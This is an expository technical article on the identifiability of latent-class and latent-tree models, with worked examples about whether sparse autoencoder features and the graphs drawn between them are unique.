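# Identifiability of Latent-Class and Latent-Tree Models and the Uniqueness of Interpretability Features

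## Background: features, latent variables and three meanings of uniqueness

A statistical model is identifiable when the distribution of the observed data leaves only one possible value for the model's parameters. If two different parameter settings produce the same distribution, even unlimited data would not be enough to tell them apart. Identifiability matters most when a model contains variables that nobody observes, such as a disease behind a set of symptoms, and statisticians have proved many theorems about when the data determine such hidden variables. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, now face the same problem. They extract "features" from a network, draw graphs of how the features depend on one another, and want to know whether different features and a different graph would describe the network equally well.

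Suppose a researcher studies a language model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Three of the resulting features seem to stand for "dog", "labrador" and "barking". The labrador feature is active only when the dog feature is, and the barking feature is active far more often with the dog feature than without it. So the researcher draws one arrow from dog to labrador and another from dog to barking. Researchers have built such graphs. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) fits a directed graph to the 64 most frequently active features of an SAE on the language model GPT-2 Medium, and *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives each feature zero, one or several parent features.

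A rival set of directions is easy to build. Let p be the direction in which the model's activity moves when a text is about any dog, and r the extra movement when the dog is a labrador. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar idea, in which "corgi" is the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for corgi in the context of dogs. One possible set contains p and r, and another contains p and q, where q = p + r.

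| The text is about | Activity | Features on, stock {p, r} | Features on, stock {p, q} |
|---|---|---|---|
| a poodle | p | p | p |
| a labrador | p + r | p and r | q |
| neither | 0 | none | none |

Both sets of features rebuild the activity exactly. With {p, q}, however, the p feature is inactive on labradors, so it means "dog other than a labrador" and is never active together with q. The arrow that stood for "every labrador is a dog" now stands for mutual exclusion, and barking needs two parents instead of one. If 20 texts in 100 concern dogs and 5 of those concern labradors, {p, r} needs 25 feature activations per 100 texts and {p, q} needs 20, so a training objective that rewards few active features favors {p, q}, the less natural reading. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes an earlier result of this kind, in which sparsity pressure can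 push an SAE to "animal-except-dog" plus "dog". Shen and colleagues use the same algebra in the opposite direction. They split a child feature's direction into a part along its parents and a remainder, then move the parental part back to the parents, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

### Activations and sparse codes

Each layer of a language model computes a vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. This vector is called the activation, h. In GPT-2 Medium it has 1,024 entries. In a vision model, the activation is the vector for one patch of an image.

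Here, a feature is a direction in activation space that a discovery method extracts, together with a strength for each input. It need not be interpretable to a person. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature more strictly as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. The first definition is safer for questions of uniqueness because it doesn't assume that an extracted direction matches something the network really uses, which is part of what we want to find out.

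Researchers usually look for directions rather than single neurons because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer encodes many more features than it has dimensions. That many directions cannot all be orthogonal, but they can be nearly so, and each neuron then takes part in many unrelated features. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons to represent each concept separately, and dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

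If superposition does hold, uniqueness is harder to get. With more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write one activation as a weighted sum. A sparsity requirement is needed to select one, and it may not be enough. For example, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in the plane, the activation (2, 1) equals two units of the first direction plus one of the second, but also one unit of the first plus one of the third. Each sum uses two directions with positive weights, so a limit of two active directions allows both.

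An SAE learns the directions and the recipe together. Its reconstruction of an activation is

h ≈ Dz + b.

D is the dictionary, a matrix with one learned direction in each column; z is the code, which lists how strongly each direction is active on the input; and b is a constant offset. A simple encoder computes the code in one pass. In the common "TopK" design, z = TopK(W(h − b)), where W is a learned matrix and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the scores (0.2, 3.1, −0.4, 1.7, 0.9) become the code (0, 3.1, 0, 1.7, 0). Training adjusts D, W and b to reduce the squared reconstruction error. Meherab and colleagues kept 13 of 256 features active on each input, while Barez and colleagues report common values of k between 32 and 150. Other designs replace the hard limit with a penalty on the total strength of the code.

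Much of the relevant statistics concerns variables with a few discrete values, so analysts often reduce each strength to 1 (on) if it exceeds zero and 0 (off) otherwise. Shen and colleagues do this when they measure how well parents cover a child. The reduction discards differences in strength, so a labrador strength of 0.1 on a passing allusion and one of 9 on a breeder's handbook both become 1. If barking grows stronger as dog grows stronger, the on/off table doesn't show it among the inputs where both are on. A zero also doesn't show that the text lacks the concept, since under TopK it means only that k other features scored higher. A text can mention a dog and still leave the dog feature at zero because it mentions many other things.

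The cut-off is also a choice. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, object in general to learning a continuous quantity first and imposing thresholds afterwards, because the thresholds have no canonical place and rescaling the quantity can change their meaning. Rescaling does not affect a cut at exactly zero, but changing the encoder's offset moves the zero point to different inputs.

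### Latent variables and their indicators

A latent variable is an unobserved variable that an analyst infers from its effect on observed variables, called its indicators. SAE features can fit this scheme in two ways. In one, the on/off features are the indicators, and the latent variable is whatever makes a group of them come on together, such as whether a passage is about dogs. In the other, the features are the latent variables, and the raw entries of the activation vector are the indicators. Anyone claiming uniqueness has to specify which of the two they mean, because the same assumption applies to different objects in each.

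The simplest case is the latent class model. It has one hidden category, and that category explains all dependence among the indicators. With classes c of probability π(c), the probability of seeing indicator values x₁ to x_m is

P(x₁, …, x_m) = Σ_c π(c) · P(x₁ | c) · … · P(x_m | c).

The product on the right expresses the assumption of local independence, which is that the indicators are independent of one another within each class. Suppose 500 of 1,000 passages are about dogs. Among these, the labrador feature is on in 200, the barking feature in 300 and both in 120, as expected under independence (500 × 0.4 × 0.6). Among the other 500, each feature is on in 50 and both are on in 5, which also matches independence. Across all 1,000 passages, labrador is on in 250, barking in 350 and both in 125, where independence would give about 88. An analyst who sees only these totals would find that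 the features look related, though the relation is due entirely to the hidden class.

A latent tree model can have several latent variables. Its variables are arranged in a tree, a graph without cycles, usually with the observed variables as leaves and the hidden ones inside. Zwiernik (2017) points out in *Latent tree models* that a latent class model is the special case in which the tree is a star. For example, in a "quartet" tree, which has four leaves, labrador and barking could be connected to one hidden variable (dog passages or not), siamese and purring to a second (cat passages or not), and the two hidden variables to each other. Under local independence, labrador and purring may be related overall but become independent once either hidden variable is fixed.

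### Directed graphs, faithfulness and Markov equivalence

When the arrows are meant causally, the standard object is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of variables joined by arrows in which no path of arrows leads back to where it started. The graph restricts the distribution, because each variable depends directly on its parents alone. For the graph with arrows from dog to labrador and from dog to barking,

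P(dog, labrador, barking) = P(dog) · P(labrador | dog) · P(barking | dog).

Labrador and barking are therefore independent given dog. If we know that a passage is about a dog, learning that the dog is a labrador doesn't change the probability that it barks.

Inferring a graph from data requires the converse assumption, faithfulness, which is that every independence in the distribution follows from the graph. This assumption can fail when effects happen to cancel. Suppose dog directly raises the probability of barking by 30 percentage points. It also raises the probability of "obedience training" by 60 points, and obedience training lowers the probability of barking by 50. The indirect effect is 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3, which cancels the direct effect. Dog and barking then look independent in the data even though an arrow joins them, and a method that assumes faithfulness would leave the arrow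 out.

Even with faithfulness, data alone may not settle which way the arrows point. Consider three graphs:

- labrador ← dog → barking
- labrador → dog → barking
- labrador ← dog ← barking

All of them imply that labrador and barking are independent given dog, and none implies any other independence. Such graphs are Markov equivalent, and we cannot tell them apart from observational data without further assumptions. In the graph dog → barking ← seal, by contrast, dogs and seals may be independent across all texts, but among texts that contain barking, the absence of a seal makes a dog more likely. Two arrows that meet at one variable, with no arrow between their sources, form a v-structure. Two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same connections (ignoring direction) and the same v-structures, a standard test that Zhang and colleagues restate.

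Zwiernik notes that choosing any vertex of a latent tree as the root and directing all edges away from it gives the same model. The observed distribution can therefore determine at most the undirected tree. Finding the edge directions requires other information, for example from switching features on and off inside the network.

### Strict and generic identifiability

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, give the definitions that most later work uses. A model assigns to each parameter value θ a distribution P_θ of the observed variables. It is strictly identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions. This definition assumes the distribution is known exactly, as it would be with infinite data, so a model can be identifiable even if its parameters cannot be estimated usefully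 from the available sample.

Taken literally, strict identifiability fails for every model with hidden classes, because nothing in the data fixes the names of the classes. Calling "dog passages" class 2 instead of class 1 changes the parameters but not the distribution. With r classes, there are r! such versions. Allman and colleagues regard this relabelling as harmless and count a model as strictly identifiable if relabelling is the only ambiguity. Models with several binary latent variables have another harmless ambiguity, since swapping on and off in any variable, so that "dog" becomes "no dog", also leaves the distribution unchanged. Three binary latent variables have 6 orders and 8 patterns of swaps, which give 48 versions of the same structure.

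Other failures do matter but are rare. Suppose every indicator in a two-class latent class model has the same probability in both classes. The data then carry no information about the class sizes, so a size of 10% for the first class fits as well as 90%. This happens only if several numbers coincide exactly. A model is generically identifiable if all such failures are confined to a set of parameter values of measure zero (a set with no volume, like a line on a sheet of paper). The standard example is mixtures of independent on/off variables, which people used for decades although they are not strictly identifiable, even up to relabelling. Allman and colleagues proved that they are generically identifiable for a fixed number of classes, provided there are enough indicators.

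Counting parameters is not enough to prove that a model is identifiable. Allman and colleagues recall an example from the statistician Leo Goodman with three classes and four binary indicators. The model has 14 parameters (4 probabilities in each of 3 classes, and 2 free class sizes), fewer than the 15 free numbers in a distribution over four binary variables. But the distributions it can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, one fewer than the number of parameters, so typical parameter values share their distribution with infinitely many others.

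How safely an exceptional set of measure zero can be ignored depends on where the parameters come from. If they are drawn from a distribution with a density, they fall in the set with probability zero. This is less clear for a trained network, because training does not select parameters in proportion to volume, and the many exact relations in language may put the parameters in the exceptional set.

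### Three things that "unique" can mean

A researcher who calls the dog, labrador and barking graph unique could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The most modest meaning of uniqueness is that retraining the SAE from another random start gives the same features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) formalize this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Their definition requires two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data to agree, within small tolerances, on both the dictionary and the codes, after matching the order and signs of their features. They chose this definition because researchers can compare two training runs without a list of the network's true concepts, which nobody has. Ordinary SAEs often fail to agree across runs.

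Uniqueness can also be a claim about models, that only one latent-variable model in a stated class yields the observed distribution, apart from harmless ambiguities. Statisticians call this identifiability, and theorems about latent classes, latent trees and measurement structure address it. The claim does not involve retraining, and it involves the network only as the source of the data.

The most ambitious claim is that only one account of the network's mechanism, the computation it actually performs, is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this the identifiability of explanation and tested it on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of three units, computed the exclusive-or of two inputs. Many different sub-networks reproduced the function perfectly, and a single sub-network could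 be interpreted in terms of logic gates in several ways. When they instead began with two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, both passed the causal tests with perfect scores, each at several places. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that in large models, a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

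In the dog case, these claims need not all be true together. If sparsity favours "dog other than a labrador", every training run may find it, and the features will be perfectly stable but still not the ones the researcher wanted. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish representations that are consistent from ones that are consistently correct. They reserve "statistical identifiability" for consistency across retrainings and use "structural identifiability" for the recovery of something real in the process behind the data, which is confusing for readers of the older literature. Stability is still worth having, because if two runs return different dictionaries, at most one of them can match the truth.

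The gap between a unique model and a unique mechanism is wider and easier to overlook, because the distribution of a network's features depends on the texts it is given as well as on its weights. Dogs and barking occur together in texts because dogs bark. A latent variable for "dog passage" could therefore explain the association between the two features perfectly and uniquely, even if the network computes the barking feature without using the dog feature. On a corpus of veterinary invoices, the same network with the same weights may show no such association. A theorem about the observed distribution applies to the network and the corpus together and does not separate their contributions.

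### The form of an identifiability theorem

Every identifiability theorem has the form "if the observed variables come from a model in class M whose graph meets condition C, then any model in M with the same observed distribution is the same model, up to a stated list of ambiguities". Generic theorems hold except on a set of parameters of measure zero.

The main theorem of Zhang and colleagues is a good example because it covers what an interpretability researcher wants to know, both which latent variables there are and how they depend on one another. It uses a measurement graph, a table of ones and zeros with a row for each indicator and a column for each latent variable. A one means that the latent variable acts directly on the indicator.

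- The class M contains models with K binary latent variables. A DAG joins them, and their distribution is faithful to it. Every combination of on and off has positive probability. The indicators are locally independent, and each responds more strongly when all its latent parents are on than when any of them is off.
- The condition C asks for two separate groups of K indicators in which each latent variable has an indicator of its own to act on (other latent variables may act on it too), and for further indicators that between them depend on every latent variable. It also asks that no latent variable's set of indicators contain another's, which is the subset condition. Many other theorems ask for pure children, indicators with exactly one latent parent, and this one does not.
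- The conclusion is that, outside a set of measure zero, the observed distribution fixes the parameters and the measurement graph up to the order of the latent variables. It fixes the latent DAG only up to Markov equivalence.

Three binary latent variables have 8 joint states. After the first step of the proof, there are still up to 8! = 40,320 ways to permute those states without changing the observed distribution. The measurement graph and the subset condition reduce these to the 48 that only reorder the variables or swap their on and off values. The premise about stronger responses rules out the swaps, leaving the 6 reorderings of the variables.

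The theorem applies only if its premises hold, and one of them fails in the dog example. The theorem requires every combination of latent values to occur with positive probability. If the latent variables are "dog" and "labrador", the combination "labrador on, dog off" has probability zero, because every labrador is a dog. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but in general not necessary, so when one fails, the structure may or may not be unique. Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that violations of the subset condition can produce real ambiguity.

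The theorem compares only models in the class M, so it does not exclude a model outside M that fits the data exactly as well. M often restricts the number of latent variables. Because redundant hidden variables allow several latent trees to yield the same observed distribution, *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (2010) considers only "minimal" trees, which contain no superfluous hidden nodes. Allman and colleagues similarly assume throughout that the number of latent classes is known, and describe this assumption as crucial to their approach. A uniqueness certificate, meaning a checked argument that no other explanation in a stated class fits equally well, is therefore of little use to a reader who does not know the class.

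The theorems also take the observed variables as given, and the choice between {p, r} and {p, q} is a choice of observed variables. If those variables are on/off features, someone has already chosen a dictionary. The rival dictionary supplies different variables with a different distribution, so each application of a theorem covers only one dictionary. A researcher could in principle prove that the latent structure is unique for each dictionary and still have two incompatible graphs.

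## Checking uniqueness for one latent class variable and for a latent tree

Suppose a researcher has chosen one dictionary and reduced every feature to on or off. The simplest structural claim about such data is that a single hidden category explains why a group of features occur together. Whether that category is unique depends mainly on how many features the group contains, and in the smallest cases uniqueness can be checked with arithmetic alone.

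### Two indicators leave the class open

Take a corpus in which 40% of the passages are about dogs. Three features respond to these passages and satisfy local independence.

| Feature | On in dog passages | On in other passages | On overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| barking | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| leash | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| puppy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.44 |

An analyst who records only barking and leash sees four probabilities: 0.30 for both on, 0.12 for barking alone, 0.14 for leash alone and 0.44 for neither. They sum to 1, so only three are free. The latent class model has five parameters: the size of the class and two rates for each feature.

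A different model, in which the hidden class covers half of the passages, fits the same four probabilities exactly. Barking is on in 74% of the class and 10% of the rest, and leash is on in 80% and 8%. The probability that both are on is then 0.5 × 0.74 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.30. The overall rates of barking and leash are again 0.42 and 0.44, so the other three probabilities also match.

Many other models also fit. Let π be the size of the class, and let d be the difference between a feature's rate inside the class and its rate outside. The covariance of two features is π(1 − π)d₁d₂, and the data determine only this product, which is 0.1152. If π changes, d₁ and d₂ can change to compensate, as long as every rate stays between 0 and 1. For barking and leash, the class in which both are more common could contain between about 26% and 62% of the passages. At the lower end, both features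 are on in every passage of the class, and at the upper end, neither is on in any passage outside it.

Neither a larger sample nor features with more than two values would help. Allman and colleagues recall that the mathematician Joseph Kruskal had already pointed this out for any table of two variables and any model with two or more classes. Such a table is a matrix, and the difficulty is closely related to the fact that a matrix can be factorized in many ways.

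### Three indicators are enough for two classes

With puppy included, the model has seven parameters and the data supply seven free numbers. Equal counts don't prove uniqueness, as Goodman's example in the background section showed, so it's worth solving the equations. The covariances are 0.1152 for barking and leash, 0.1152 for barking and puppy, and 0.0864 for leash and puppy. The third central moment T, the average product of the three features' deviations from their means, is 0.013824. In the model these quantities are

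C₁₂ = π(1 − π)d₁d₂, and likewise for C₁₃ and C₂₃,

T = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)d₁d₂d₃.

Squaring T and dividing by the product of the three covariances removes every d:

T² / (C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π)) = 1/6.

Since (1 − 2π)² equals 1 − 4π(1 − π), this gives π(1 − π) = 0.24, so π is 0.4 or 0.6. For barking, d₁² = C₁₂C₁₃ / (0.24 × C₂₃) = 0.64, so its rates in the two classes differ by 0.8. With an overall rate of 0.42 and π = 0.4, they must be 0.9 and 0.1. The solution with π = 0.6 is the same model with the class names swapped.

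An extra assumption can rule out even this exchange of names. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats repeated yes/no judgments by a language model as indicators of a hidden true label. Its proof also requires at least three judgments. To fix the names, it assumes that the false-positive and false-negative rates sum to less than 1. Barking, as a detector of dog passages, has error rates of 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 0.2. Exchanging the names would raise the sum to 1.8, which the assumption rules out.

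The calculation also shows that each of the three indicators must differ in rate between the classes. If puppy were on equally often in both, two of the covariances and T would be zero, leaving the analyst with only two useful indicators. Weak indicators cause a milder version of this problem. If all three features had overall rates near 50% and differed by only 0.1 between the classes, T would be 0.000048, while its standard error with N passages would be roughly 0.125/√N. It would take almost 7 million passages to reduce the standard error to the size of T.

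Three indicators also provide little test of the model. Its seven parameters can usually match the seven free numbers in the data, whether or not local independence holds. The model still implies some inequalities, such as that each correlation (in absolute value) must be at least the product of the other two, but many wrong models satisfy them. A fourth indicator gives 15 free numbers against 9 parameters, so the data can contradict the model. Three indicators are therefore the minimum for uniqueness, but anyone who also wants evidence for the two-class model should use at least four.

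### Kruskal's theorem

Kruskal's theorem, from 1977, extends the three-indicator rule to more classes and to indicators with more values. For each indicator, write a matrix M with one row per class and one column per value of the indicator, so that each row contains the probabilities of the values in that class. The Kruskal rank of M is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. In the form that Allman and colleagues use, the theorem covers a model with r classes, all of positive probability, and three locally independent indicators. If

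I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

then the distribution of the indicators determines the class sizes and all the rates, up to the names of the classes.

In the dog example, the matrix for barking has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the matrices for the other two features have rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). In each matrix, neither row is a multiple of the other, so the Kruskal rank is 2. The three ranks sum to 6, which equals the theorem's minimum of 2 × 2 + 2. If puppy were on in 44% of both classes, the rows of its matrix would be identical, its Kruskal rank would be 1, and the sum would be 5, which is below the minimum.

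Kruskal rank is stricter than ordinary rank because it requires every set of that many rows to be linearly independent. An indicator with rows (0.9, 0.1), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) for three classes has ordinary rank 2 but Kruskal rank 1, because its distribution is the same in the first two classes.

The condition involves the true rates, which are not observed, so in practice an analyst fits a model and checks the Kruskal ranks of its estimated rates. If the sum of the ranks is large enough, no other model with r classes has the same distribution as the fitted one. But estimated rates are almost never exactly equal. A feature with true rates of 0.44 in both classes might have estimated rates of 0.43 and 0.45, and its matrix would then have full Kruskal rank although the feature contains no information about the class. It is therefore better to report how far apart the rates are, with error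 bars, than the ranks alone.

### More classes: typical models and worst cases

Three on/off indicators cannot meet Kruskal's condition for three classes. Each indicator's matrix has two columns, so its Kruskal rank is at most 2. The three ranks therefore sum to at most 6, and the condition requires at least 8. Allman and colleagues solve this by merging indicators into three groups and treating each group as a single indicator with more values. With four classes and five on/off indicators, for example, the groups can have two, two and one indicators. A pair has four joint patterns, so the matrices have 4, 4 and 2 columns. For typical rates, these are also the Kruskal ranks, and they sum to 10, the minimum required for four classes (2 × 4 + 2).

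The same grouping works for any r. With on/off indicators, the model is generically identifiable if there are at least 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 of them, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For three classes, this gives five indicators, which is the minimum because Goodman's example shows that four are not enough. If the analyst sorts each feature's strength into four levels instead of two, the logarithm has base 4, and the formula gives five indicators for 16 classes instead of nine.

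The exceptional set contains many models that people have reason to propose, so these numbers are less favorable than they look for someone with thousands of features. Suppose the four classes come from two yes/no properties, whether a passage is about dogs and whether it is formal. If the barking feature depends only on whether a passage is about dogs, its rate is exactly the same in formal and informal dog passages. Any claim that a feature does not depend on something is an exact equality of this kind. Accordingly, Ouyang and Xu (2021) note in *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* that the generic conditions apply to unrestricted latent class models and not directly to restricted ones.

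Tahmasebi, Motahari and Maddah-Ali (2018), in *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures*, start from the same objection. In population genetics, many variables have exactly the same distribution in several subpopulations, which puts the parameters in a set of measure zero. They therefore study the worst case, counting only the indicators that distinguish all the classes. An on/off indicator does this if its rate is different in every class. A model with at least 2r − 1 such indicators is identifiable whatever its class sizes and rates, but some models with fewer are not.

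| Classes | On/off indicators for generic identifiability | On/off indicators for a guarantee in every case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 7 | 15 |
| 16 | 9 | 31 |
| 100 | 15 | 199 |

Counterexamples are easy to construct. One that follows the method of Tahmasebi and colleagues has four classes and six features, and all six features have the same rates. The generic result needs only five features.

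| | Class sizes, in 64ths | Rate of every feature in each class |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 21, 35, 7 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 |
| Model B | 7, 35, 21, 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |

No class in model A has the same rates as a class in model B, yet both models give every pattern of the six features the same probability. For example, all six features are on with probability 0.0217 in both models. This does not contradict Kruskal's uniqueness result, because its condition is not met. The features are alike, so "on, off" is as probable as "off, on" in every class, and each pair of features has only three useful patterns. The three pairs give a total of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, but the condition requires at least 10.

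Adding a seventh feature with the same rates makes the model identifiable, but the probability that all seven are on differs between the two models by only about 8 in a million. The example is unusual because its features all have exactly the same rates. The theorem covers features with nearly equal rates, since they lie outside the exceptional set, but telling the candidate models apart could still take an impractical amount of data.

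Some analysts settle for local identifiability, which means that no other parameter values in a small neighborhood give the same distribution. They can test it with a matrix calculation, or fit the model from many starting points and check whether equally good fits have different parameter values. These checks catch a continuous family of solutions like the one for barking and leash, but they do not exclude a distant solution that fits equally well, which the different starting points may never reach. Published conditions can be wrong even for local identifiability. Ouyang and Xu show that conditions published in 2004 for models with covariates (background variables that shift the rates or class sizes) were necessary but not sufficient.

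All of these results assume a given number of classes. Without a limit on that number, uniqueness fails. *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* points out that a hidden variable with 2^m states can reproduce any distribution of m on/off indicators. Half as many states are enough, because each state can fix the values of all but one indicator and set the probability of the last, so eight classes can fit any distribution of four on/off features exactly.

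One way to choose r is to penalize the number of parameters. Zhang (2002), in *Hierarchical Latent Class Models for Cluster Analysis*, calls a model parsimonious if no model with fewer parameters gives the same distribution of the observed variables. Given enough data from a parsimonious model, a penalized likelihood score ranks that model above every model not equivalent to it. This supports a choice of r only if the true model is among the candidates.

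### Four leaves and how to group them

Zhang addressed a different problem. Local independence is often false, and an analyst who ignores the leftover dependence between indicators attributes it to the latent variable and can end up with spurious classes. Suppose the features "labrador" and "barking" occur together because of dogs, and "siamese" and "purring" because of cats. A two-class variable for "pets" cannot account for all four features. Adding classes improves the fit, but the new classes are only combinations of the two topics. Zhang's solution is a latent tree with several hidden variables.

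For example, the quartet tree from the background section has an inner edge between its hidden variables "dog passage" and "cat passage". Suppose each feature has a correlation of 0.8 with its hidden variable, and the hidden variables have a correlation of 0.5 with each other.

For on/off variables in a tree, the correlation between any two is the product of the correlations along the path that joins them. Labrador and barking have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, as do siamese and purring. Any dog feature and any cat feature have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. The rule works because the average of a variable, given its neighbor, is a linear function of the neighbor, which is always true when the neighbor has only two values. Devroye, Lugosi and Zwiernik (2024), in *Learning latent tree models with small query complexity*, describe this linearity as the only essential assumption.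 Linearity also holds for Gaussian variables, but it can fail for variables with three or more values.

There are three ways to divide four features into two pairs. For each, multiply the correlations within the two pairs:

- labrador with barking, siamese with purring: 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.4096
- labrador with siamese, barking with purring: 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.1024
- labrador with purring, barking with siamese: 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.1024

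The largest product belongs to the true grouping. The other two are equal because both include the inner correlation twice. Their ratio to the largest, 0.25, is the square of the inner correlation, so the analyst can recover the correlation of 0.5 between the two hidden variables. If the inner correlation were 1, the two hidden variables would coincide and all three products would be equal, as with a single latent class variable. Three different products, or two large ones and a small one, rule out a tree of on/off variables.

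Sums are often easier to work with. If the distance between two variables is defined as d = −ln|ρ|, where ρ is their correlation, distances add along a path. A leaf edge has length 0.223 and the inner edge 0.693, so labrador is 0.446 from barking and 1.139 from siamese. The test becomes the four-point condition, which requires the two largest of the three sums of distances to be equal. Here the sums are 0.893, 2.279 and 2.279. A theorem that Peter Buneman published in 1974 shows that distances fit some tree if and only if every set of four points meets this condition, and that the distances then determine the tree and all its edge lengths. Devroye and colleagues stress that uniqueness requires every edge to have positive length.

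Variables with more values need another distance. If J is the table of joint probabilities for two variables, and Mᵢ and Mⱼ are diagonal matrices of their individual probabilities, then

dᵢⱼ = −ln( |det J| / √(det Mᵢ · det Mⱼ) )

also adds along paths, provided that all variables, hidden ones included, have the same number of values. With two values it reduces to the distance based on the correlation. For barking and leash in the first example, det J is 0.30 × 0.44 − 0.12 × 0.14 = 0.1152, which is their covariance.

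### Rebuilding a larger tree

The tree must be minimal for the answer to be unique. *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* gives two conditions that ensure this: each hidden variable must have at least three neighbors, and no two variables joined by an edge may be independent or perfectly dependent. A hidden variable with only one neighbor has no effect on the rest of the tree. One with two neighbors only subdivides an edge, since a correlation of 0.8 between two variables is the same as correlations of 0.9 and 0.889 along a path through a hidden variable.

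The requirement of three neighbors is another form of the three-indicator rule. In the quartet, "dog passage" has only two features of its own, but siamese can serve as the third indicator because it has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with "dog passage" through "cat passage". The analyst can then calculate the share of dog passages by applying the formulas for the covariances and the third central moment to labrador, barking and siamese. So correlations between pairs give the shape of the tree and the strength of its edges, and triples of features give the sizes of the hidden classes.

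Lee and Gu (2025), in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, trace the identification of such trees to work by Judea Pearl and Michael Tarsi in 1986. Recursive grouping, a later method described in *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models*, rebuilds the tree from the leaves inwards by checking how the difference dᵢₖ − dⱼₖ changes as k runs over all the other variables. In the quartet, it works as follows.

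1. Compare labrador with barking. Their distances to siamese differ by 0, and so do their distances to purring. A constant difference, strictly between −dᵢⱼ and dᵢⱼ, means that the two are leaves with the same parent. (If the difference always equaled dᵢⱼ, variable j would itself be the parent of i, so an observed feature can also sit inside the tree.)
2. Compare labrador with siamese. Their distances to barking differ by −0.693 and their distances to purring by +0.693. The difference is not constant, so they are not sibling leaves.
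3. Give labrador and barking a new hidden parent, and do the same for siamese and purring.
4. Compute the distances to the new parents. From labrador to its parent the distance is half of 0.446 + 0, or 0.223, which corresponds to the correlation of 0.8. Between the two parents it is 1.139 − 0.223 − 0.223 = 0.693, which corresponds to 0.5.
5. Repeat with the hidden parents in place of their children. Here only two variables remain, so join them and stop.

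With exact distances, the procedure recovers every tree that meets the two conditions. For m variables its running time grows at most as m⁴.

In practice, distances are estimated from data, so the four-point condition never holds exactly. The groupings of different sets of four variables can contradict one another, and finding the tree that agrees with the most of them is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for all cases. Maximum-likelihood fitting of a latent tree is also NP-hard. Recursive grouping still converges on the right tree as the sample grows, provided the data come from a latent tree.

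Size is another obstacle, since a dictionary with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. Devroye and colleagues give a randomized method that looks up only a fraction of the distances. If no variable in the tree has more than 10 neighbors, their bound is about 9 million lookups on average for this dictionary. The method can skip the other distances because it relies on the assumption that they fit a tree. It would therefore miss most violations of the four-point condition, and a researcher who wants to certify the tree must test further sets of four features separately.

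### The tree does not show where its arrows start

Any hidden variable in a latent tree can serve as its root, so the distribution of the features doesn't determine the direction of the inner edge. Suppose half of the passages are about dogs, and 60% of these are also about cats, compared with 12% of the other passages. Cat passages then make up 36% of the corpus, and the correlation between the two topics is 0.5. This model has an arrow from dog to cat. A model with the arrow reversed starts with the 36% of passages that are about cats. Of these, 83.3% are also about dogs, compared with 31.25% of the remaining passages. In both models, 30% of passages are about both animals. The rates at which the four features respond to their topics are also the same, so the two models give the same distribution.

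In this step, which Zhang calls root walking, the root moves to a neighboring hidden variable and the arrow between the two reverses. Repeating the step can move the root to any other hidden variable, so a tree with ten hidden variables has ten versions with different arrows, and no data on the features can distinguish them. The arrows from hidden variables to features are the same in all ten versions, but only because the model forbids arrows from a feature to a hidden variable. Lee and Gu state the same assumption explicitly for their own model.

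Zhang advises choosing the root based on the purpose of the analysis and knowledge of the subject. This is reasonable for clustering, where the root is just the variable by which the analyst wants to group the data. A researcher who interprets the arrows as causes inside a network needs a better reason, because a root chosen for convenience would determine the direction of influence between topics.

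### Loops and second parents

The four-leaf test can also detect some kinds of departure from a tree, but not others. The table gives the three products for the quartet and three altered versions of it. Every variable is on half the time, and "dog" and "cat" stand for the hidden topics.

| Structure | (labrador, barking) × (siamese, purring) | (labrador, siamese) × (barking, purring) | (labrador, purring) × (barking, siamese) |
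|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.4096 | 0.1024 | 0.1024 |
| Another hidden cause acts on barking and siamese | 0.4096 | 0.1024 | 0.1152 |
| Barking and siamese each depend on both dog and cat | 0.3136 | 0.2704 | 0.1936 |
| Only barking depends on both dog and cat | 0.3584 | 0.1664 | 0.1664 |

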